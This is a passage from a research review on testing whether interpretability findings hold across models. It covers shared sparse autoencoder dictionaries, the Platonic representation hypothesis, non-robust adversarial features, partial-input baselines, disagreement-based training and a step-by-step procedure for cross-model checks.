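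Instability of this kind can make a cross-family test uninformative. Suppose a feature reappears in 5% of dictionaries for its own model, and a second model uses the same feature. If the same rate applies there, the second model's dictionary will miss the feature 95% of the time, so a miss is almost no evidence that the second model lacks it. At a rate of 95%, a miss would be 20 times as likely if the second model lacked the feature as if it had it. Researchers therefore need to measure the within-family baseline first, and they can compare features that fail it only as groups, by the space they span.

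### One dictionary for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own matrices for encoding into and decoding from the dictionary. The four models divide text into tokens differently, so an alignment step first finds stretches of text that end at a token boundary in all four. In about half of the training steps, the active features are chosen by adding up their scaled strengths across the models. In the rest, they are chosen using one randomly picked model and applied to all four, which prepares the dictionary for use with each model alone.

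The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the models' activity as separate dictionaries did. When 128 features were selected independently for each model on the same piece of text, all four models had 59 in common on average. A typical feature's strength in one model correlated at 0.79 with its strength in another. Correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between features that Ognev and colleagues paired after training separate dictionaries.

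The evidence that shared features do the same thing in each model is weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored features on how well they track the input and how strongly they influence the output. These scores had average correlations between models of 0.52 and 0.48, respectively. The correlations were only 0.37 to 0.46 for a measure of whether changing a feature alters the output as its label predicts, but above 0.9 for the clarity of the labels. Ognev and colleagues conclude that shared features function only partly the same way in different models.

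### Agreement by construction

A shared dictionary can produce the agreement it is supposed to measure. Selecting active features jointly across models makes the same features active in every model by definition. SPARC, an earlier method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection, but lower ones when each model's features were selected separately.

The training objective also favours shared features. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature. A concept that both models use would reduce each model's reconstruction error by 1, for a total of 2, while a concept that only one model uses would reduce that model's error by 1.5. The dictionary would learn the shared concept, even though the other matters more to the model that uses it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) studied this bias in crosscoders, the standard kind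 of shared dictionary. In artificial data with known concepts, the crosscoders consistently learned shared concepts before those exclusive to one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and several for pro-Chinese-government narratives only in Qwen. A standard crosscoder found just one broad pro-government feature. But in the artificial data, reserving space also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

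Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly rewards two of their three signs of sharing: choosing the same features and giving them correlated strengths. To address this, they freeze the dictionary and attach models that had no part in creating it. These models agreed with the original four about as well as the four agreed with each other. This shows that the dictionary suits other models, but the agreement could still come partly from the training, because each new model's encoder learned from the features that the original models had selected. An encoder can learn to detect anything that the model's activity reveals, whether or not the model uses it.

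The same problem affects *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which first translates the activity of four models into a common space and then trains one autoencoder there. Any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, and a model added later did equally well. But the autoencoder received activity that was already aligned, so the overlap mostly measures the quality of the translation.

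A null control would help separate real agreement from agreement that the method imposes. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, trains a second crosscoder after shuffling the conditions it compares. The study accepts a split into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder finds at least twice as many specific features as the shuffled one. For two models, the equivalent would be to retrain the dictionary after pairing one model's activity on each text with the other's activity on an unrelated text. Any agreement that remained would come from the method.

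### Do matching features have the same effect?

A feature can recur reliably without having the expected effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features that control translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four search settings, but only one improved translation when strengthened and harmed it when removed. The other 21 had effects that were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction. These searches were repeated within each model, but recurrence across models doesn't guarantee an effect either.

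The strongest causal evidence across families comes from a method that doesn't use sparse autoencoders. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction in a model's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation from one language model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Adding a rotated direction to the second model's activity pushed it towards the intended word. The effect was 92% as large as with the best unrestricted linear map. Because a rotation can't stretch or skew the directions, the two models must arrange them in a similar shape.

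Rotated directions also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL-2B's visual activity for a photograph of a dog. Qwen's output then identified an elephant.

This result doesn't show that an autoencoder's features would transfer equally well. Murphy and Brostow defined each direction by a word in both models' vocabularies, so they knew in advance which directions should correspond. An unsupervised feature isn't defined by a shared word, and its effect can depend on the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues found that deleting a single-word feature usually made the model less likely to produce the word. With one family of autoencoders, however, the word almost always returned to within twice its earlier rank, apparently because other features compensated. They attribute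 the difference to how the autoencoders were trained.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is correct, features found in one capable model should tend to recur in others.

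The evidence comes from comparing how models arrange the same items. Researchers give about 1,000 images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarities between all pairs of items. Both scores were higher for more capable language models.

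Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models score higher on some similarity measures even if they have nothing in common. For unrelated representations, CKA grows roughly with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of values that describe each item and *n* is the number of items. In this comparison the ratio reached 8. Researchers also usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't depend on the model's width. It is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

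Gröger and colleagues correct for this with a permutation baseline. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle in every layer, and again take the highest score among the layer pairs. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

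where *s* is the real score, and anything below τ counts as zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the apparent improvement came from size alone.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

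| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The global trends weakened a great deal but did not disappear, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.45.

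### Is there any global convergence?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length, and counted the links two models shared. This overlap generally rose with capability, even after calibration, but the trend flattened when they also required the lengths of the links to agree.

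But the tree may not be a very global measure. Every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links made up about 88% of the links two models shared.

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration of CKA. The highest score after shuffling comes from whichever layers score best by chance, and these may not be the layers that produced the highest real score. For the first generation of Llama models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right.

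Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 language models rank the distances between sentences. The correlation between models' rankings was about 0.53 overall, but only about 0.10 among the closest sentences. These results are compatible with those of Gröger and colleagues, despite appearing to contradict them, because Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree at each distance scale, whereas Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement increases with capability. For feature findings, the low correlation among the closest sentences suggests that two models can agree about broad topics and still differ on fine distinctions.

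*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) reported new evidence for convergence. Earlier that year, Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend didn't extend to newer language models. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 models and found that the result depended on the captions. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46. With careful human descriptions it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Neighbour overlap was not significantly correlated with scores on a test of mathematical reasoning.

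With good captions, separately trained vision and language models shared just over 30% of their neighbours. This was more than the overlap between the image and text parts of CLIP, which were trained on matching image-text pairs. Two models of the same kind shared about 50%.

### A common world or common training data?

Models might converge because they learn about the same world, or because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes the first explanation precise with a theorem. If text and images are two renderings of one world, and the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world, then models trained separately on each will learn the same representation up to a rotation. A shared world could therefore be enough to make models converge, but the theorem doesn't show that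 real photographs and web pages meet its conditions.

Agreement between text and images is better evidence for a common world than agreement between two language models, which may have been trained on many of the same web pages. It still isn't decisive, because people may make similar choices about what to photograph and what to write about. Murphy and Brostow's rotations also worked for image classifiers trained without text, but those classifiers learned from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which are named human categories.

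The differences between models are easier to trace to their training. The features for American exceptionalism in Llama and pro-government narratives in Qwen presumably reflect each developer's data and what its training rewarded. If training can give one model a feature that others lack, similar training can give several models the same feature. Separating the two explanations would require models trained with the same method on different data, and others trained with different methods on the same data.

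Even if models converge on the structure of the world, the features they share can still be shortcuts. Hummingbirds and feeders do occur together, and both photographs and captions reflect this. A vision model and a language model could therefore both correctly associate the two, while a classifier built on either model could still predict a hummingbird at an empty feeder.

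## How different must the second model be?

The second model has to differ from the first in whatever could have produced the false finding, as Schupbach's account of robustness implies. That may be the architecture, but it may also be the random seed, the training method or the part of the input that the model sees. Even a vision model and a language model can share a shortcut, and language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

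### Patterns too faint to see

Researchers can make a network mislabel almost any image by changing its pixels very slightly. People usually can't tell the result, called an adversarial example, from the original. The same changes often fool networks with other architectures. To explain this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. An attacker who alters these patterns would fool any network that has learned them.

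"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function *f* that gives each image *x* a number. Each image also has a label *y* of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker changes every image, within a set limit, to make *y*·*f*(*x*) as low as possible. Suppose ear shape and a faint texture each give +1 or −1 and match the label in 80% of images, so both average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If invisible changes can reverse the texture but not the ears, the attacker can make the texture point to the wrong label in every image. Its average then falls to −1, while the average for ear shape stays at 0.6. The texture is therefore a useful but non-robust feature.

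To find out whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features could teach the right labels. For example, they altered an image of a dog slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, every image looks mislabelled. In one version, they chose the wrong label at random for each image. In the other, every class had a fixed wrong label, so the visible shape of a dog always went with the same one. They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary images with the correct labels.

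| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed version is the more convincing test, because any visible features the new network learned would have lowered its score.

One possible objection was that the new network had somehow copied the first one's weights. Ilyas and colleagues, replying to the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, said that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, which rules out copying of that kind. Changing the architecture was the right control here because the copying explanation depended on the architectures being the same. They had also trained five architectures on images altered to fool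 a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50, as we would expect if they were learning the same patterns.

### When a retrained copy is different enough

Some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one trained network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed such examples using ten more networks of the same design, each trained from new random weights. If *f* is the network under attack, *f*ᵢ one of the others, *y* the true class and *t* the wrong class that the attacker wants, the attack looks for a small change to the image that minimises

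*L*(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*)

where *L* is the usual classification loss. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Nakkiran tried the resulting images on a freshly trained network and then repeated the fixed-class experiment with them.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new copy in the same way | Accuracy of a network trained on the altered images |
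|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A new network trained on the examples that fooled only one network learned almost nothing about the real classes. Its accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing because it had learned to match visible objects with their fixed wrong labels. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples exploit features of the data and others exploit bugs in a single model. Ilyas and colleagues agreed and replied that they had never claimed features were the only cause.

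Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured this distinction in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. If the output hardly changes, the attack has exploited a quirk of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, many of the weakest successful attacks exploited such quirks, while stronger ones mostly altered patterns that the copies also used. A second test gave a similar division. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, but 85.7% of those designed not to transfer returned to the correct one.

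A copy trained with a new seed is therefore different enough to expose a quirk of one training run, but not a feature that the architecture or training method favours, because every copy shares both.

### The same patterns under other training methods

All the networks in these experiments learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features would still be useful to networks trained without labels. They compared supervised training with three alternatives. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image in similar ways, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

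They first made two new versions of each dataset. For each original image, they picked a different image at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced internal activity in a trained network similar to that produced by the original, and gave it the original's label. They used an ordinary network to make the non-robust version and an adversarially trained network to make the robust one. Adversarial training means training on attacked images, which makes a network rely less on faint patterns.

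Li and colleagues trained each method on both versions, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal activity. To measure the relative usefulness of the features for each method, they divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. The overall score is the lowest of the four.

On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. With supervised training alone, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures with supervised training, but poorly between supervised and contrastive training, even when both used a ResNet-50. A check that changed only the architecture would have confirmed the non-robust features, even though changing only the training method would have cast doubt on them.

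Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels. The table shows each method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after learning from those features.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

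Each method did best with its own features, although contrastive learning did almost as well as masked modelling with the masked network's features.

The design of the main comparison favoured the robust features. Li and colleagues put no limit on how far the pixels could change in the robust version, so the original object could become visible. In the non-robust version they allowed only a very small change, so the visible object was random and unrelated to the label. A method that learns without labels gains little from representing a faint pattern when the image also contains an unrelated object. The results in the table partly answer this objection, because the images used there started as random noise and contained no competing object.

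The non-robust features were also of some use to the other methods. Their relative usefulness for contrastive learning was 0.433. If ordinary contrastive training reached the 78.5% accuracy that Li and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, well above guessing.

The adversarial examples transferred poorly partly because of how Li and colleagues made them. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's representation of the altered image away from the original's, lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between training methods is not absolute.

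### What counts as a real feature?

Ilyas and colleagues consider a pattern a real feature if it predicts the label in natural images, whether or not people can see it. Li and colleagues think a real feature should be useful whatever the training method. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a mark that an attacker adds to the training images of one class. The mark predicts the label but contains no information about the class. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) discusses their result as a difficulty for the original theory, which researchers had developed mainly for supervised learning.

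*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, is closer to the first view. It argues that these features can't be mere overfitting, because they help predict the labels of new images, and that people may miss them because human perception is limited.

The two sides mostly defend different claims. Ilyas and colleagues give good evidence that non-robust features predict the label in these datasets. Li and colleagues don't refute that, but their experiments show that the features depend much more on the training method than agreement between architectures had suggested. Neither result shows whether the features will work on other data.

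Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-class experiment on five medical image datasets in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). Networks that could learn only from non-robust features had a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on tissue slides (11% by guessing) and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (50% by guessing). The researchers then compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on test images with added noise, blur, contrast changes and similar faults.

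| Dataset and network | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarially trained | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarially trained | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The ordinary networks were better on clean images and much worse on degraded ones, as networks that rely on shortcuts tend to be. The pneumonia data were an exception. Mouton and colleagues used one architecture and artificial faults, so images from another hospital might give different results. They also note that training the ordinary networks on degraded images might have narrowed the gap.

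Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, doubt that faint patterns in the data are the main explanation. They start from superposition, the overlap between feature directions that sparse autoencoders are meant to separate. Because of this overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by only 0.2 raises "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. On this account, the relabelled images can teach a new network because the attack encodes mixtures of useful features, even if no single faint pattern in ordinary photographs corresponds to "cat".

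In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, by measuring how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the network's activity. If superposition does make networks easier to attack, the two networks in a cross-model check could be open to the same attack without having learned a faint pattern from the photographs.

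### Models that see only part of the input

Another way to make the second model different is to hide information from it. For example, in textual inference, the task that Kohli gave to nine language models, a classifier labels a hypothesis as implied by a premise, contradicted by it or neutral. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label, so if a classifier that sees only the hypothesis succeeds, the hypotheses must contain clues to the label. Agreement in this kind of check therefore counts against the original finding, because the second model can reach the right answers only by using clues that the task was not meant to provide.

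Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses of SNLI, a large inference dataset. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always predicting the most common label. A logistic regression and a neural network that also used only the hypotheses were about as accurate, so the model family made little difference.

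The clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. Paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. They often used "no" or "nobody" for contradictions and general words such as "animal" or "outdoors" for sentences that the caption implied. The example in their instructions contained both "animals" and "outdoors", which may have led them to use such general words. Neutral sentences tended to be longer because workers added details. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak and colleagues found that a model given only the hypothesis did significantly better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

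Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They tested three networks that read both sentences.

| Network | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The three networks have different designs, but their results are so similar that comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The simple classifier revealed it because it had no access to the premise.

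These figures don't prove that the three networks relied on the clues, because the hard examples may also be harder in other ways. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that a restricted model's success shows that a cue exists, "not that models use it". That study audits models that judge which step of an AI agent's run caused a failure. It moves a cue within the record of a run and leaves the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses the same problem for inference. A researcher could keep the hypothesis, swap in an unrelated premise and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

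A restricted model can also reveal a problem with the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studied datasets that label the decisive step in an agent's failed run. Rules that used only a step's position did well on some of them. On one dataset, replaying the runs could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures. For the rest, the label followed a convention. Where few failures had a real decisive step, the label nearly always marked the point at which the agent gave up. On the confirmed cases alone, the best positional rule did little better than chance. Any family of classifier trained on the original labels could have learned the same convention.

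Researchers can restrict image models in a similar way. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 so that it judged small square patches separately and ignored their positions. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a standard 224 × 224 image, the right class was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. A model evidently doesn't need an object's overall shape to do well on ImageNet. It is less clear whether the patches are shortcuts, because some, such as a bird's eye, are legitimate evidence of a bird, while others, such as part of a feeder, are not. By contrast, a hypothesis-only model's success is suspicious whichever words it used.

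### When the restricted model fails

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) warn in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a restricted model's failure doesn't prove a dataset is clean. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, choosing the words so that the pair gave away the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
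| **A in premise** | Implied | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Implied | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Implied |

Each code word appears once with every label, so a single code word is not enough to predict the label. A model can exploit the code only if it sees both sentences, and it can then get every answer right without understanding either one.

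Feng and colleagues then looked for a natural example. A hypothesis-only version of BERT, a language model, correctly classified 70.1% of the ordinary SNLI test examples. Giving it the last noun of the premise as well raised this to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", it correctly answered "contradiction". In the training data, children near cameras were usually smiling.

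Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to people. It may not be useless here, since a person might also guess that a boy in front of a camera is smiling. But the example shows that a model can get the right answer by combining a fragment of the premise with the hypothesis, without working out how the two sentences relate.

Removing the easy examples doesn't solve the problem either, because it can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly with the other two labels and become a clue again. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, notes that a high score from a restricted model doesn't show which cue the model used, so a researcher who wants to name the feature still has to look for it.

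A restricted model that has found a shortcut can help train a better model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model in this way. Researchers multiply the two models' predicted probabilities and train the main model on the combined result. Where the restricted model is already confident and right, teaching the main model the same clue barely improves the combined prediction. This method works only if researchers know which part of the input to hide.

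### Training a second model to disagree

If nobody knows where a shortcut might be, researchers can train the second model to label the training data correctly but give different answers from the first model on a set of unlabelled inputs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes one such method, D-BAT, and reports experimental evidence that this kind of diversity can help against shortcuts.

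Suppose every dog in the labelled pictures has a watermark and no cat does, while in the unlabelled pictures watermarks are equally common on both. The first model relies on the watermark. For two classes, the second model's training loss is

*L* = (average classification loss on labelled pictures) + α × (average of −log[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂] on unlabelled pictures)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities for "dog" and α sets the importance of disagreement. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models would give different answers if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities.

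The first model might give an unlabelled picture of a watermarked cat a 0.9 probability of being a dog. If the second model also gives 0.9, the probability of different answers is 0.18 and the disagreement term is 1.71. If it gives 0.1, the probability of different answers is 0.82 and the term is 0.20. A second model that relies on face shape fits the labelled pictures as well as one that relies on the watermark, but its answers differ from the first model's for half the unlabelled pictures. Its average disagreement term is then about 0.96, so training favours learning face shape.

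But the second model could do even better on the disagreement term with a useless rule. If the unlabelled pictures are slightly different, perhaps blurrier, the model could follow the watermark on sharp pictures and reverse the rule on blurry ones. It would still fit every label, and its disagreement term would be 0.20 throughout. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that the second model has found another real feature.

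DivDis, a related method, is less open to this problem because it asks for independent answers instead of opposite ones. It trains several classifiers on top of a shared network, with three terms in the loss:

*L* = (classification loss on labelled data) + λ₁ × (mutual information between the classifiers' answers on unlabelled data) + λ₂ × (difference between each classifier's mix of answers and the expected mix)

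Mutual information measures how much knowing one classifier's answer helps predict another's. It is zero for watermark and face shape in the unlabelled pictures, because the watermark appears equally often with each face shape. It is as high as possible for two classifiers that always give opposite answers, because either answer determines the other. The last term stops a classifier from making its answers independent by calling every unlabelled picture a dog. Somebody then has to decide which classifier relies on the intended feature, usually by labelling a few of the pictures on which they differ.

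Both methods depend on the unlabelled data. If every unlabelled dog has a watermark and no cat does, a model that relies on shape will agree with one that relies on the watermark in every case. The training loss will then push the second model away from both features and towards noise or a false distinction like the blur.

These methods train models by gradient descent, which needs a smooth score, so researchers use a substitute for the count of differing answers. The 2025 paper finds that existing substitutes are not Bayes consistent, which means that even a model with the best possible score may not disagree as often as it could. A search that finds no accurate model that disagrees may therefore have missed one.

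A successful search is more informative. If a second model matches the first one's accuracy on new labelled images but relies on a different real feature, both models belong to the same Rashomon set. Close agreement between ordinary models would then reflect a shared bias toward the easier feature.

More recent versions mostly use disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several classifiers on one shared network to rely on different properties of the unlabelled data, then treats inputs on which they disagree as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which uses aerial and satellite images, creates unfamiliar inputs by blurring each training image with a probability of 30%. It trains all its classifiers to predict the correct labels for the sharp images but to give different predictions on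 the blurred ones. Such classifiers could be good at detecting unfamiliar images and still all rely on the same shortcut, because blurring an image does not necessarily separate the shortcut from the real feature.

### Inputs that divide two models

Ordinary test data can hide large differences between two accurate models, because the models must agree on most of it. Two classifiers that are each 99% accurate on 1,000 test images can disagree on at most 20 of them, and some of those 20 may be mislabelled.

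In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan and colleagues propose creating inputs on which two models disagree. In a simple version, a researcher starts with any image and picks a different class for each model, such as "dog" for model A and "cat" for model B. The researcher then adjusts the pixels to raise a score, which is the smaller of A's probability for "dog" and B's probability for "cat". If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the score rises only if B's probability does. A high score means that both models are confident and at least one is wrong.

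People then label the images. Because the two models disagree about each image, every answer contradicts at least one of them. The researcher doesn't need to know the right label in advance, which is an advantage over ordinary adversarial examples, where the altered image has to keep its original class. An adversarial example may also fool both models in the same way, in which case it doesn't show how they differ.

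A feature check is useful when it finds a visible difference between images that the models treat differently. If model A relies on the watermark and model B on face shape, the search can produce a cat's face with a watermark, which makes the watermark an obvious possible cause of the disagreement. But if both models rely on the watermark, it can't make them disagree, and the search will find some other difference. The search may also find a faint pattern that affects only one of the models. People will then see an ordinary picture and learn only that this model is easy to fool.

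Researchers can instead look for existing images on which two models disagree. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet test images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140. They argue that non-robust features misled the ordinary network on the 2,140 images, although nobody had altered them. When they removed the finest detail from these images, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right.

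That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinary network was wrong on all 2,140 images by definition, so any change to them could only raise its accuracy. Similarly, the selection of images for Spurious ImageNet guaranteed poor results for the networks used in choosing them. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the group and 873 new ones in, which suggests that many were borderline.

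Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with other architectures, each time pairing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. The groups of misleading images were about the same size but contained mostly different images, with a Jaccard similarity typically below 0.15 between two groups. Unrelated groups of this size would score about 0.02, so the architectures may share some of these weaknesses. However, a second architecture would miss most of the images that mislead the first.

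Changing the training method revealed cases that the ordinary network's accuracy alone would not have shown, but retraining the ordinary network with a new seed might have revealed many of them too. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,140 images a second ordinary ResNet-50 would get right. Without that within-family baseline, we can't tell how many of the ordinary network's mistakes came from non-robust features and how many were specific to one training run.

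## How is a check carried out from start to finish?

Researchers should make most of the decisions in a check before they train the second model. Once they have seen the results, they can easily find a reason to count a near match as agreement or to drop a model whose results conflict with the finding.

### The procedure

1. State the claim and whether it covers one model, one dataset or data from elsewhere. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that such claims should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong.
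2. List the rival explanations, such as a quirk of the first model, an artefact of the attribution method, leaked test data or a shortcut. Nobody designs a test for a rival they haven't thought of.
3. Choose a second model that would give a different result if one of those rivals were true. It may belong to another family, learn by another method or see only part of the input. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each look for one suspected cue. Sharpness and contrast gave away the COVID-19 cases in one public collection of X-rays, COVIDx, but not in three others.
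4. Fix the agreement score and the threshold for passing. If the claim concerns one feature, the score should too, because a correlation between full rankings says little about any single feature.
5. Bring both models to similar accuracy. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, suggest comparing interpretations across many families, but warn that a model that fits the data badly will also give a poor picture of it.
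6. Train each model several times to get the within-family baseline. A plain logistic regression usually reaches the same weights whatever the seed, so it needs a new data sample for each run.
7. Run a null control, in case the analysis itself produces the agreement.
8. Remove the feature and its near copies, then retrain both models. In González's peptide data, attribution alone made a gene column look important although it didn't help prediction.
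9. Edit the feature in individual inputs without changing their true labels, and edit something irrelevant as a control. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, recommends such edits because a model can encode a cue without relying on it.
10. Test the models and the feature on data that other people gathered elsewhere. The earlier steps use data from a single collection process, and a shortcut created by that process can pass nearly all of them.

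### Bringing two models to similar accuracy

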